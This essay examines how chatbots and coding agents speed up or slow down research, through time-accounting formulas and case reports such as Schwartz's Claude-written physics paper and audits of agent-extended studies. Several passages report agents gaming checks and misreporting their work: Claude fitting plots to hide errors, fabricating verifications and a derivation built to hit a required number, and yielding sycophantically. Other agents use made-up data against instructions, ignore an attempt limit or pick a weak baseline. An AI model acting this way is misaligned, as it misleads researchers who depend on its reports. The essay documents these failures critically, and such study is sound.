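# Using a chatbot as a research assistant: where it saves time and where it fails

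## The research loop and how to count the time it saves

A large language model is a program, trained on large amounts of text, that writes text and code in response to instructions. Most people use one as a chatbot, such as ChatGPT or Claude, by typing requests and reading the answers. A coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, is a language model with access to a computer's files and programs, so it can open a dataset, write a script, run it and fix it if it crashes. Researchers now use both for work that professors have often given to graduate students. They use them in the research loop, the cycle of turning an idea into a small experiment, testing it, changing something and testing again.

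Many users say the tools save them hours or days, and some of that is surely real. But the time saved writing code can be lost again in reading it, and work that contains an uncaught mistake looks at first like time saved.

### What changed when the model could open files

A model can use only a limited amount of text at once, called its context, and someone has to supply anything outside it again. Harvard Agentic Science, a guide hosted by Harvard's physics department, gives the example of a user who uploads a 300-page textbook to a chatbot and asks where a derivation appears. The user may well get a wrong page number or a chapter that does not exist. With code, the problem was mostly tedium, because the researcher had to paste in a file, copy the reply into an editor, run it and paste the error message back.

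A coding agent moves the material back and forth itself. It can search the textbook with a tool and reread the part it needs. Brookings' *The train has left the station*, an introduction for social scientists, lists analysis scripts, paper drafts and databases as files that agents can create and edit. Agents can also run the files and find errors in them. The distinction is less clear now that chatbots can run some code too, but the practical difference is still whether the user or the agent moves the files and error messages.

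Researchers may still supervise a chatbot closely when it has access to tools. In March 2026, Mishra-Sharma wrote in *Long-running Claude for scientific computing* that most scientists using agents still managed each step in conversation.

### One pass through the loop

In *My week using Claude Code*, the machine-learning researcher haewonc describes a small and fairly typical case. haewonc had a new method and wanted to know its effect. There were two candidate architectures (neural network designs), six benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule) and two hyperparameters (settings chosen before training) to which the method was still sensitive. If we assume, for illustration, three values for each hyperparameter, that already makes 2 × 6 × 3 × 3 = 108 combinations.

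haewonc came up with the idea and made it precise, which was more work than it sounds. One question was which configuration maximised a metric called the KR gap. Training curves are noisy, so "maximised" could mean several things. haewonc asked the agent to smooth the curve and suggested counting a gap only if it stayed above 0.1 for more than 50 consecutive steps. Claude Code's planning mode returns a plan and clarifying questions, so the researcher can correct the plan before any code is written. Asking the agent for the idea itself, such as a better architecture, never produced a good one.

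That last verdict applies to models of the GPT-5 generation, and today's are much stronger, but the division of labour seems to have lasted. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analysed over half a million messages from academic scientists. Scientists developing a specific research question usually brought the question themselves and asked ChatGPT to refine or evaluate it, while those still choosing a direction often asked it for proposals.

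For the experiment, haewonc next asked Claude Code to implement both architectures, make them configurable and write a script to launch all the runs. The runs finished a few hours later, and the agent wrote the code to analyse them. haewonc estimated that the analysis would have taken two hours by hand. That estimate covers a single script, and haewonc did not time the reading and thinking that followed.

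The machine-learning professor Dimitris Papailiopoulos, quoted in Willison (2026), says a first answer now comes back "basically for free, in terms of human effort". Before, Papailiopoulos would have put together something clumsy or asked a student to run a short test. But a first answer can be far from a good one. Papailiopoulos gave two agents the same prompt, asking for the smallest network they could train to add two 10-digit numbers with at least 99% accuracy. Codex's network had 1,644 parameters, while Claude Code's had 6,080. Other people have since built networks with far fewer.

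Checking is the part of the human's work that is easiest to underrate. In another task, haewonc asked an agent to write tests for code that computes DockQ, a score for how closely a predicted protein complex matches the real one. The tests were supposed to use realistic coordinates and exact expected values, but the agent returned tests such as comparing a structure with itself, which must give 1. Code that leaves out the wrong atoms can also pass that test. haewonc then found that a test that would catch this fault was hard for a person to design too.

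charleslow, in *On ML Experiments*, went further and tried to have Claude Code replicate a paper on film search from start to finish. The paper's method was to have a language model write search queries from the text about each film. The agent used a template instead, "What movie is" followed by the title, so every query contained its own answer. Accuracy rose above 99%, and the agent did not stop to investigate. It also kept using made-up data in the full run, against explicit instructions. Ordinary software tests are little help here, because machine-learning code can run without a single error and still compute the wrong thing. Even the side on which the code pads short inputs can change the results. charleslow could not get this arrangement to work and turned to a middle course, in which the researcher writes a detailed specification, the agent implements one phase, and the researcher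 reviews the code before the next.

Sometimes a researcher can build the check once and reuse it. In The Transmitter's *How to collaborate with AI*, a neuroscience lab describes looking for an equation for how neurons in the mouse visual cortex respond to the orientation of an image. The team wrote a fixed program that scored any candidate equation against recordings, then let a model propose improvements. In 45 minutes, and for $8.25, the system tried a few hundred candidates and found one that fitted. The humans chose the objective and the scoring rule, prepared the data, and recognized why the winning equation mattered. Even with a good reference to check against, the researcher has to watch how the agent runs the check. When Mishra-Sharma had an agent rebuild a cosmology program and compare it with the established version, the agent for a while ran the comparison at only one setting of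 the parameters.

The remaining step is extension, applying the method to new or larger data. The researcher supplies the data and decides what still counts as the same analysis, and the model returns adapted code and results. In *The Land and the Edge*, shekkizh reports that moving a familiar idea to a different dataset or domain used to take weeks and now goes far faster, provided the agent has the right context. In haewonc's project, easier analysis also meant that small questions about hundreds of runs, too tedious to pursue by hand, got answered.

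If a researcher asks enough questions of 108 combinations, however, some will look good by luck. Lijo (2026) works out a similar case in *Counting the Bandages*. If a model's true success rate is 80% on every task in a set, and someone keeps only the tasks where at least nine of ten attempts succeeded, the kept tasks will appear about 93% reliable on those attempts. On fresh attempts, the figure will return to 80%. In *Agentic AI and Social Science Research Practice*, the political scientist Pepinsky (2026) describes a related worry, which he calls a hunch, that an agent's interpretation may follow the wording of the prompt. The researcher would then get the hoped-for result without knowing which analyses the agent left out. Pepinsky expects to hand over data cleaning and plotting but is very sceptical about handing over interpretation.

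### The time account

Lijo's accounting suits all of these steps. For any task,

time with the model = specifying + waiting + checking + expected repair,

where expected repair is the chance that the check turns up a fault, multiplied by the time it takes to fix. Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, divides the human effort in nearly the same way and adds the work of cutting a task into pieces the agent can handle.

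In an invented example, a researcher could do a task alone in 10 hours. With an agent, specifying the task takes half an hour and checking the result takes 2 hours. In 40% of cases, checking leads to 4 hours of repair, which averages 1.6 hours per task. The agent's running time isn't counted because the researcher does other work meanwhile. The total is 0.5 + 2 + 1.6 = 4.1 hours, a saving of 5.9 hours. If checking takes 8 hours instead, because the researcher has to rebuild half the analysis before trusting it, the total is 10.1 hours and nothing is saved, even though the model is just as good. A perfect model would remove only the repair. In the first case that would leave 2.5 hours, so the researcher could be at most four times faster than working alone.

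Measured speedups shrink in the same way. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) report in *GDPval*, an OpenAI benchmark of professional tasks, that the average task takes an expert 404 minutes. GPT-5 produced a draft in about 4.5 minutes, roughly 90 times faster. But reviewing a draft took 109 minutes, and graders preferred the model's version to the expert's only 39% of the time. If the expert redoes every losing task from scratch, the expected total is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes, and the speedup falls from 90 to 1.12. The same calculation for the older GPT-4o gives 0.87, which means that using it is slower than working alone.

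Assuming that every losing draft must be redone is harsh, since many were usable. Lijo also recalculates assuming that repairs take no time, and gets 3.56. Today's models would win more of these comparisons, but a higher win rate does not by itself shorten the 109 minutes.

How much time a chatbot saves depends heavily on whether a machine can check its output. Liang argues that tests and formal proofs can make checking nearly effortless, however large the output. The work of specifying remains, on this argument, because a test can show that an answer is wrong but not what the researcher wanted. With the neuroscience lab's scoring program, for example, checking each extra candidate took almost no effort, and the thinking went into the scoring rule.

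The account so far leaves out errors that get past the check. Lijo imagines an analyst who needs 90 minutes to write a one-page financial brief by hand. With a model's draft, the analyst compares the figures with the company filings, corrects two of them and finishes in 34 minutes. A colleague who accepts the same draft because it looks right finishes in 6 minutes. The colleague saves more time but sends the client the two wrong figures.

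Lijo divides the minutes saved per task by the extra errors per task to find how long an error can take to fix before the tool stops saving time overall. In a trial with management consultants, on a task chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly, those without the model took 37.7 minutes and 84.5% of them were right. Those with GPT-4 and some training in prompting took 26.2 minutes, and 60% were right. The model therefore saved 11.5 minutes per task but added 0.245 errors, so it saved time overall only if someone could later find and undo a wrong answer in under about 47 minutes.

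In Lijo's model, how much checking is worthwhile depends on three quantities: the average time κ needed to find a fault that is there, the time R to repair it, and the time c lost later if it is missed. Checking saves time only when the chatbot's error rate is above κ/(c − R). With κ = 5 minutes, R = 10 and c = 600, that threshold is about 0.85%. Above it, a person who checks sensibly lets the same 0.85% of errors through however good the chatbot is, so a better chatbot speeds up the work without lowering the final error rate. Someone who believes the chatbot errs ten times less often than it does can appear to save 12 minutes per task but lose 33.5 once the missed errors are counted. These results depend on simplifying assumptions, including that each draft has at most one important fault. Lijo tested the over-trust prediction on AI reviewers and got the expected result, but this is little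 direct evidence about people.

### When only part of a project goes faster

A research project also contains work that the model barely touches, such as waiting for data or arguing with co-authors. If a share f of the original time goes s times faster and the rest stays as it was, the whole project goes faster by a factor of

1/((1 − f) + f/s).

With f = 0.3 and s = 3, the overall speedup is 1/(0.7 + 0.1) = 1.25. Even if that 30% took no time, the speedup would be only 1.43. Computer designers know the formula as Amdahl's law. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) applies it to AI in chip design, where a tool that does a fifth of the work 20 times faster speeds up the whole by a factor of 1.235.

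The factor s has to count the time spent on specifying, checking and repair. For the invented 10-hour task, s is 10/4.1, or about 2.4, however fast the agent types. The share f varies a lot between fields. haewonc says that implementing, running and analysing usually take most of the time, and with f = 0.7 and s = 3 the project goes 1.88 times faster. A laboratory biologist who spends most of the week at the bench has a much smaller f.

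In practice, the rest of the work usually changes too. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) followed 718 firms as they adopted AI coding tools. Coding productivity rose, but output did not rise to match. With agents, code reviews took longer and a larger share of changes needed revision. Scientists interviewed for *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) similarly describe a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and substantial time spent verifying what the models produce. The formula also assumes a fixed project. A researcher who uses the freed hours to run more experiments may finish no sooner but learn more.

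### What each kind of evidence can show

Case reports, such as haewonc's or Schwartz's account of doing physics with Claude (*Claude-shaped science*, 2026), are the best source on how an error arose and who noticed it. They cannot show the average time saved, because people choose which projects to write up and nobody repeats a project without the chatbot to see how long it would have taken.

A step test gives the model one step of the research loop, often with a known answer, and counts how often it succeeds. The success rate is good evidence about the chance of repair, but it is weak evidence about the rest of the time account. *Queue & AI* (2026) points out that such benchmarks miss review time, errors that survive review, and the rework those errors cause later.

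A randomised trial, which assigns access by chance, is the safest way to tell whether the tool itself caused a difference. Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) reports that researchers given Claude Code had started 14% more projects than a control group after six months, but had not submitted or posted more papers. A trial measures an average effect, which doesn't show how many tasks the tool helped with. When Lijo reanalysed a trial of AI tools on 246 programming tasks, the data were consistent with the tools having helped on anywhere from 3% to 82% of them. Trials are also getting harder to run. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that more developers now decline to take part because they do not want to work without AI, and that timings are unreliable for people who run several agents at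 once.

Usage records show what people asked for and what they did next, without relying on memory. Liao and colleagues used them to find that scientists followed up on about a third of requests with a question, a check or a revision. It is harder to tell from a log whether the work was right. In a study of Claude Code sessions, Anthropic looked for evidence of success such as passing tests or committed work, but a test that compares a protein structure with itself would pass even if the structure were wrong.

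Surveys can cover whole weeks of work, including the hours away from the screen, but the savings they record are self-reported, like the nearly seven hours a week in Codreanu and colleagues' survey. In a May 2026 survey by the research organisation METR, the median respondent reported working 3 times faster with AI but estimated that it increased the value of their work by a factor of only 1.4 to 2. METR's own staff, who knew of earlier gaps between perceived and measured speed, gave the lowest estimates of value. Comparing users with non-users in a survey adds another problem, because the users may have been more productive before they adopted the tools. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) acknowledges this possibility for its finding that researchers with coding agents posted more working papers than their peers.

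## One physics paper produced under close supervision

In the last two weeks of December 2025, the Harvard physicist Matthew Schwartz used only written instructions to get Claude Opus 4.5 to produce a complete paper in theoretical physics. The paper came out in January 2026, and in March he described the work in *Vibe physics*, a post on Anthropic's science blog. He also put an early draft online, so readers can compare it with the final version and see what went wrong.

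### The problem and the rules

When an electron collides at high energy with its antiparticle, the positron, the two can turn into quarks and gluons, which produce sprays of particles called jets. The C-parameter is a number that describes how the particles are spread out. It is 0 if they all leave in two opposite directions and 1 if they spread evenly in all directions. With three particles, it is at most 3/4, which occurs when they have equal energies and fly off at 120 degrees to one another, and higher values require at least four particles.

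Physicists calculate how often each value of C should occur through increasingly fine approximations. In the first, with three particles, the predicted distribution drops straight from a finite value to zero at C = 3/4, an edge called the Sudakov shoulder. The next approximation allows a fourth particle and contains terms in ln(C − 3/4) and its square. These grow without limit just above the edge, so the approximation predicts a spike that can't be real. To correct this, physicists use resummation, adding up the most troublesome terms from every level of approximation to get a smooth curve.

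Catani and Webber had studied this shoulder in 1997, and in 2022 Schwartz and two colleagues had resummed the shoulders of two related quantities, thrust and heavy jet mass. The C-parameter still needed the same full treatment. Schwartz chose this problem because it resembled the projects he gives second-year graduate students, which usually follow up an earlier study and are almost certain to work. He was confident he could do the calculation himself, so he could check every step. He reasoned that models could already do first-year coursework, and that if they failed at a second-year project, they would certainly fail at the open-ended ones that come later.

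He first asked for the whole paper in a single prompt, and every leading model failed badly. He then set himself strict rules. He would give Claude Code only text prompts, never edit a file himself and never paste in his own calculations. He could paste in output from GPT or Gemini if he had also steered those models by text alone.

Every equation in the paper had to come from a model, but some of the physics came from the prompts, which can contain a good deal of it. At one point, Schwartz told Claude that it was using a formula that held only for three particles and should start from the general formula and expand that.

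### From 102 tasks to a draft

Schwartz asked Claude, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 each for a plan, then had the models merge the best parts. Claude broke the merged outline into 102 tasks in seven stages, from the basic geometry to the final documentation.

Claude Code worked through the tasks in order, writing one file per task and a summary for each stage. It read its earlier summary before each new task, so it could look up results that no longer fitted in its context. The file for the first task, online as Anthropic's *Detailed Review of the Thrust/HJM Shoulder Paper*, summarises the 2022 paper and lists what might be useful for the C-parameter. Schwartz found this tree of files very helpful.

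The first pass took about two and a half hours, and even that needed supervision. In the first stage, Claude said it was ready to move on after 7 of the 14 tasks. Schwartz noticed, and Claude agreed it had miscounted. In the second stage, it crashed and lost its context, and later it tried to merge two tasks. Schwartz told it to do one task at a time and let him see each summary before it continued.

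Claude then compiled EVENT2, an old Fortran program that simulates these collisions, and wrote scripts to analyse the output. It ran the program well but made mistakes with factors of two and in sorting events into bins. After a few tries, the theory and the simulation agreed.

Claude then turned its notes into a paper. The first attempt was poor, and Claude kept leaving out results. Schwartz therefore made it go through the task files one by one before each new section, and it often found formulas in the paper that did not match the notes. By the end of the third day, Claude had finished 65 tasks and written 20 pages, with plots and references. By 22 December the draft looked professional, and Schwartz began reading it carefully.

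### What Schwartz found when he read it

Claude had been adjusting parameters to make the plots match instead of looking for the mistakes that kept them from matching. When Schwartz questioned a term containing ln 3, Claude admitted that it had only been masking the problem. Most of the errors were small, and Claude could fix them once Schwartz pointed them out. After a couple more days, Claude found nothing new when he asked it to look for errors.

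The plot with the uncertainty band was still wrong. Theorists estimate the uncertainty of this kind of calculation by varying a few energy scales that the exact answer would not depend on, then shading the range of curves they get. Schwartz had asked Claude to vary three scales, known as hard, jet and soft. Claude dropped the hard variations because it thought they were too large, then adjusted the curve to make it smoother. The plot looked just as Schwartz had hoped, and he later called it too good.

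The final paper, Schwartz's *Resummation of the C-Parameter Sudakov Shoulder Using Effective Field Theory* (2026), includes the hard scale in its uncertainty band. The band covers 11 × 3 × 3 × 5 = 495 combinations of settings and is about ±15–20% near the shoulder. The curve also has a small jump at C = 3/4, which Schwartz attributes in the text to the limits of the approximation.

The false verifications are perhaps more worrying, since they affect the check itself. Schwartz asked Claude to confirm that the resummed formulas reduced to the ordinary approximation when expanded, as they must. Claude repeatedly produced documents that appeared to confirm this but used coefficients found nowhere in the paper, and it admitted this only when Schwartz challenged it. It had also simply asserted how low-energy gluons change C, and it got a different answer when he made it start again from first principles.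 In the code, Claude replaced a formula with a simpler one it had seen in other examples, and it took hours of debugging to find that the simpler version agreed with the expected result by construction.

Claude also had trouble with conventions. Physicists can define the same quantity with different signs or factors, and this project used some non-standard choices. Claude kept reverting to the textbook definitions, even after Schwartz had made it write down the chosen ones. In *Using Large Language Models as a Co-Author in Undergraduate Quantum Group Research*, the mathematician Kuan (2026) describes having the next version of the model, Claude Opus 4.6, write a whole paper comparable to what advanced undergraduates produce in an eight-week summer programme. Kuan reports a similar problem, listing the model's overly literal handling of differing conventions among its limitations. Claude's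 method also reduced the time for one computation from 60 hours with a 2023 program to under a minute.

### The central error

The most serious mistake was in the formula that the rest of the paper depends on. This formula splits the calculation into a hard function for the three original particles, a jet function for each of the three jets, and a soft function for low-energy gluons. In the December draft (Schwartz, *Next-to-Leading Logarithmic Resummation*, 2025), Claude took the jet functions from the 2022 paper on thrust and heavy jet mass and changed only their scale.

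That does not work for the C-parameter. The three original particles lie in a plane, and C rises above 3/4 only if something moves out of that plane. Suppose a jet splits in two and so acquires a mass m, in a collision of total energy Q. If the split is at an angle φ to the plane, it raises C by

(9/2) sin²φ × m²/Q²,

which is zero for a split within the plane. In the draft the increase is (8/3) m²/Q² at every angle. Averaged over all angles, the correct value is (9/4) m²/Q², which is not very different, and this may be part of why the mistake looked natural. Schwartz himself did not see it at first. It took him hours to establish that the jets were the problem, and then one prompt to get it fixed. He told Claude that this part was wrong and that it had to derive a new jet function from first principles, which it did.

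Claude stated the assumption openly in the draft, listing the jet functions among what carries over from the 2022 paper. But asking Claude to check again was unlikely to expose the error, because Claude had made other parts of the draft agree with it.

The clearest example is a consistency test. The final prediction must not depend on an arbitrary energy scale that physicists introduce during the calculation, so four numbers in the draft have to add up to zero. The hard function contributes −47/3, the two quark jets together −8, and the gluon jet −23/3, so the soft function must contribute +94/3. In an appendix, Claude presented a direct calculation of the soft function that gave exactly 94/3, and called the agreement a nontrivial check.

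Claude had worked out what the answer needed to be and then written a derivation that reached it. The derivation could not have been a real calculation. The formula behind the 94/3 is 12C_F + 2β₀, where C_F is a constant for how strongly quarks emit gluons and β₀ depends on how many kinds of quark there are. At this level of approximation, the soft function describes a single gluon emitted by the three original particles, so the number of kinds of quark doesn't affect it. The final paper has 2(2C_F + C_A) ln 3 instead, where C_A is the corresponding constant for gluons and the ln 3 comes from the 120-degree angles.

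Comparing the draft with known results did not reveal the error either. The coefficients of the two logarithms are the same in the flawed draft and the final paper, and both agree with Catani and Webber and with the simulation. In the correct calculation, the ln 3 terms from the jets and from the soft gluons happen to cancel in these coefficients. A good match with the simulation therefore could not show that the jet functions were right. Comparing the paper with Claude's notes could not show this either if the notes contained the same assumption.

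A fresh model would not necessarily have found the problem. In the essay *We are in the era of Science Slop*, another physicist describes giving several models a different paper, largely the work of GPT. Gemini 3.0 called it a breakthrough, but reversed that assessment as soon as the physicist mentioned earlier work. GPT-5.1 correctly said that the paper contributed nothing new. But none of the models pointed out that the paper's central criterion did not address the theories under discussion.

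### What helped

Getting the results right took about a week. Schwartz had Claude write out every calculation in far more detail than the paper needed and led it through the field's standard cross-checks, including whether the answer stays the same when the arbitrary scale changes and whether the formulas give the ordinary approximation in the right limit. Each check revealed bugs in the equations or the code.

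Claude had not known which checks to run, but once Schwartz named one, however briefly, Claude finished it in about five minutes. Schwartz thinks a student who didn't know how to do these checks might need two weeks for each. This is probably where the model saved him the most time, but he had to know what to ask for.

Schwartz also had GPT and Gemini check the written-out calculations before he read them. The models caught some of each other's errors, and GPT solved the hardest integral, in the soft function, after Claude had struggled with it. In the paper's statement of contributions, Schwartz credits Claude with all the calculations, including this one. He thanks GPT and Gemini separately. He took agreement among all three models as a good sign, but he still went through everything himself and found a few places where all three had missed terms. None of them could correctly apply MS-bar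 subtraction, a standard procedure for removing infinities, and they could not sort out a leftover log(4π).

Written rules helped a little. Schwartz used Claude Code's file of standing instructions to ban phrases such as "this becomes" and "for consistency" where they covered a skipped step. Claude had to show the calculation or admit that it did not know. The rule made sense after the invented soft-function calculation, but Schwartz says it was not enough to make Claude's verifications honest.

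He also learned to ask Claude to check more than once, because it tended to stop after finding one error. He recommends asking until it finds nothing new. But he notes that if he pressed Claude on one point for long enough, it would eventually give the answer he seemed to want, whether or not it was justified. Because of this tendency, known as sycophancy, a changed answer after several requests is weak evidence that the earlier answer was wrong.

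### How far others have tested the result

Schwartz is satisfied that the final paper is correct and calls its central formula a valuable contribution to quantum field theory. He reports that other physicists are using the formula and that a follow-up project will compare it with experimental data. Existing data are sparse in this region, so a precise test may require a new collider.

Some mistakes remained in the paper. In the version dated 7 January 2026, the derivation of the new jet term first uses φ = 0 for a jet that splits at right angles to the plane, and a few lines later for one that splits within it. The resulting formula is still correct, as a shorter derivation from the definition of C confirms. But the inconsistency is in the part that Claude had to redo, and three models and an expert missed it.

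Physicists who responded in public mostly discussed what the experiment means for their field. Chua (2026), in *Is 'vibe physics' the future?*, reports on a conference session in Denver where Schwartz predicted that language models would surpass human intelligence within five years. Matthew Ginsberg of Google DeepMind, speaking for himself, strongly disagreed. He argued that asking good questions is the essence of physics and that models give the consensus answer. Schwartz's project doesn't settle the disagreement, because he chose the question himself. Schwartz agrees that models can't yet tell which problems are interesting, and both men thought this might change within a decade.

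In *What AI Physicists Are Missing and What They Aren't*, the former particle theorist 4gravitons objects that the main purpose of a student project is to train the student, so a model that needs the same supervision is not very useful. 4gravitons also complains that a different paper, by OpenAI and several physicists, doesn't include the prompts and outputs, so nobody can tell how much the model contributed. This complaint applies much less to Schwartz's account because the draft and the task files are available.

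Later papers on AI in physics, including *A Scientific Human-Agent Reproduction Pipeline* (2026) and *The Future of AI-assisted Physics* (2026), cite the result, but citing it doesn't require redoing the calculation. Neither Ginsberg nor 4gravitons disputes the calculation itself. For now, confidence in it rests mostly on Schwartz's own checks.

### The time claim

Schwartz estimates that the project would have taken him three to five months without AI, and one to two years with a second-year student. It took two weeks, which makes it about 6 to 11 times faster than working alone and 26 to 52 times faster than working with a student. His claim that the model sped up his research tenfold is near the top of the first range.

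These figures compare calendar time, and the speedup may differ when measured in hours of work. The project used 270 Claude sessions, 110 versions of the draft, and 50 to 60 hours of human oversight, according to the numbers at the end of the account. If Schwartz had worked on the problem alone for 40 hours a week, three to five months would be roughly 520 to 870 hours, and the model would have made him 9 to 17 times faster. But few professors can give one calculation all their time. At 10 hours a week, the total would be 130 to 220 hours, and the speedup only about 2 to 4 times. He does not say which estimate is closer.

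If he had met a student for an hour a week, one to two years of supervision would have taken about 50 to 100 hours of his time. On that assumption, the model saved him little time, and possibly none. But the result came much sooner and didn't require a year or two of a student's work, though that work would also have left the student better trained.

Almost all the human time went into supervising and checking, so a more reliable model might have shortened the project a lot. A faster one would hardly have shortened it, because Claude's first pass through the tasks took only two and a half hours.

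As in other case reports, the baseline is an estimate, and Schwartz's could be too high or too low. He is also only one expert, and an unusual one, since he co-wrote the paper that served as the template and has worked with machine learning for over a decade. Someone who knew the field less well might have accepted the 22 December draft and finished in a few days with a paper whose central formula was wrong.

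The choice of problem also matters. Schwartz picked one that he knew could be solved and whose every step he could check, which makes checking easier. He writes that he has since been trying more ambitious problems with models, and that most of these attempts fail. He runs four or five projects at once and does all his research with language models, but he is not producing a paper every two weeks and says he sees no reason to. The tenfold figure therefore should not be read as ten times as many papers.

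Anthropic, which published the account, has an interest in success stories and would have had less reason to publish a failed attempt, so there is good reason to doubt that the speedup is typical. The reported errors are more credible because they don't make the product look good and readers can partly confirm them from the draft.

However, the text-only rule slowed Schwartz down, because he had to describe corrections he could have typed himself in seconds. He has since gone back to writing his own papers, partly because he enjoys it and partly because it helps him think.

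Similar work would probably need less supervision now. In a later post, 4gravitons describes how Anthropic's Claude Science carried out a significant next step in another theoretical physics programme, without much guidance and for about $1,000. Another group reached most of the same result at around the same time, with much less help from AI.

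## Case reports of extending published work to new data and methods

Nobody had a finished answer to compare with the shoulder calculation that Schwartz supervised, but a researcher extending published work can start by having the model rerun the original analysis. If it reproduces the published numbers, it has probably read the data and applied the method correctly. Those numbers don't cover the new part of the work, so the researcher needs another way to check the new results.

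### Three more elections for a vote-by-mail study

In 2020, the political scientist Andrew Hall and three co-authors published a study of universal vote-by-mail, in which every voter automatically receives a postal ballot. California, Utah and Washington had introduced it county by county. They compared counties that had switched with counties in the same state that had not yet, using elections from 1996 to 2018. Turnout rose by about two percentage points, and they concluded that neither party gained an advantage.

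On 3 January 2026, Hall released a paper in which Claude Code repeated this study and extended it to 2024. In the Niskanen Center interview *Can AI vibe research replace social science*, Hall says he first used the ordinary chatbot to make a plan. Claude Code then downloaded the original data, translated the code from the statistics program Stata into Python, collected the new election results, ran the analysis and wrote the paper. All this took less than an hour, with very little oversight.

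Graham Straus, a doctoral student at UCLA, then extended the study by hand and compared the two versions. *How Accurately Did Claude Code Replicate and Extend A Published Political Science Paper?* (Straus and Hall, 2026) reports that the replication was exact. Hall co-wrote the summary, but Straus did the audit independently.

The new data were mostly right too. Claude Code correctly identified when 29 of 30 California counties adopted the Voter's Choice Act, the law under which counties were switching. It was wrong about Imperial County, which voted to adopt the law only in July 2025. Straus had made the same mistake at first and corrected it after reading a press release. Where Claude Code and Straus had both collected results for the same election, their figures for vote share and turnout correlated above 0.999.

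However, Claude Code left out the 2020 and 2024 races for governor and senator in Utah and Washington. It collected 378 new county results but missed these 204. The omission hardly changed the estimates, because every county in both states was already voting by mail, so the missing results could not be used to measure the effect of switching. Claude Code also based turnout on votes for president instead of using the original definition.

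Straus found a more awkward problem while rebuilding the data. Up to 2018, only California counties that adopted the Voter's Choice Act switched to universal vote-by-mail. In 2020 the state sent every voter a ballot because of the pandemic, and it later made this permanent. Claude Code kept treating counties outside the Act as if they had no universal vote-by-mail, so Straus ran the analysis both ways. The estimates below are in percentage points and allow each county its own curved trend over time.

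| Estimated effect on | Original study, to 2018 | Claude Code, to 2024 | Straus, counting adoption of the Act | Straus, counting universal mail ballots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic vote share | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Turnout | 2.1 | 2.1 | 1.7 | 2.2 |

Using the agent's rule, Straus got nearly the same answer as the agent. With a rule that follows the original question, the estimated Democratic gain was three times as large. The standard errors for vote share are 0.3 to 0.4 points, so we can't tell from these estimates whether the gain is real. From 2020 on, every county in the three states had universal vote-by-mail, so the newer elections contain almost none of the comparisons that the method needs. This problem is arguably the most important point in the audit, but the summary's list of Claude Code's errors omits it. The agent copied the old procedure accurately, but that was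 not enough because the law had changed what the procedure measured.

Claude Code did worse still on analyses that were not in the original paper. It never compared the effect before and after 2018, which was the first thing Hall had asked for. When Straus ran that comparison with the same curved trends, the estimated effect on Democratic vote share was 1.9 points lower in the later period. Claude Code also dropped the county trends from its additional analyses, although they had changed the main result. When asked to try leaving out 2020, it left out 2024 instead. According to the paper, the analysis for one chart covers only counties that eventually adopted the Act, but the code has extra steps to include the others.

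The time saved is hard to estimate. The figure of "less than an hour" covers only producing a draft that nobody had checked. Because the agent had kept poor records of where its data came from, Straus had to collect much of the same information again, and collecting it is a large part of the work in an extension like this. Straus dated the audit five days after Hall's release but did not report how many hours it took.

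### Faster versions of eleven algorithms

A researcher can keep a published algorithm's data and ask only for a better method. In *Applying an Agentic Coding Tool for Improving Published Algorithm Implementations*, Suwannik (2026) tried this with eleven papers, in fields from bioinformatics to network security. One came from a student seminar, and Suwannik looked for the other ten with Deep Research, a ChatGPT feature that searches the web and writes a report. These had to be journal papers published after 2021 with public code and data. The code also had to run within 30 seconds on at least two datasets, though Suwannik relaxed this for machine learning.

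Claude Code received each paper with a one-paragraph prompt to pick a measure and a dataset with clear room for improvement, reproduce the published result, and then try up to 20 new versions, recording the idea and outcome of each. It was to stop as soon as it beat the published result.

The agent reported that it beat all eleven, each within a working day. A program for combinatorial optimisation (finding the best of a huge number of arrangements) ran 193 times faster. A bioinformatics program ran 10.5 times faster on typical inputs and 34.3 times faster on large ones. A physics library solved a harder problem than its users needed, so the agent removed the computationally intensive step.

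Some of the comparisons are weaker than they sound. In pattern mining, the agent's program was 6.4 times faster than an older, classical method. Claude Code had chosen to compare against that method because it easily beat the paper's own method on the same dataset. In network security, the original simulator was proprietary, so the agent used a simplified substitute and 50 test networks instead of the paper's 200. The reported doubling of the defence's success rate therefore compares results from two different simulators. In graph machine learning, which uses data about connected items, Claude Code had not beaten the published accuracy after 20 attempts. It ignored the 20-attempt limit, continued to 38, and improved the result by replacing the paper's method with another one.

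Suwannik considers critical judgement the human's most important contribution. The agent sometimes used the wrong file as the dataset, or used artificial data, and gave no warning because the results looked plausible. In other experiments, Suwannik thought the dataset was too small to be reliable and told the agent to switch to another. Suwannik also had to define improvement more exactly. For example, if a paper's comparison table included a rival method that did better than the paper's own, "outperform the reported results" could mean beating either method.

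Someone also has to check whether an improvement is new and worth having. In one experiment, the agent noticed that a problem could be split into segments and solved by dynamic programming, a standard technique that builds the full solution from solutions to smaller parts. It wrote that nobody in this literature had done so. That may be true, but confirming it takes a proper literature search, which Suwannik did not do for any of the eleven. Suwannik also did not audit the code line by line or run it outside Claude Code. Suwannik acknowledges this and calls the results preliminary. The working day therefore covers only producing a candidate improvement, and most of the checking remains to be done.

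The stopping rule adds a statistical problem. If a worthless change has a 5% chance of beating the published score by luck, the chance that at least one of 20 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, and over 38 attempts it is 86%. Luck cannot make a program 193 times faster, but it could easily produce a small gain in accuracy, so a gain of that kind needs a test on data that the agent did not use in its search.

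### A keystroke dataset with no figure to match

Suwannik's agent had a number to beat, but the project described in *Claude the scientist(?)* began without a very specific hypothesis. The neuroscientist Mike X Cohen, writing as mikexcohen, had a public dataset of 236 million keystrokes from 168,000 people and wanted to know how people's typing changes just before and after a mistake. He first planned to have Claude write only the code that prepared the data. Claude did this well, so he began treating it more like a postdoctoral researcher, and it ended up writing most of the paper.

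Cohen deliberately used Claude in the browser. Claude wrote the code, and Cohen ran it and gave Claude the results and plots. This arrangement kept him involved in every step and probably saved the project.

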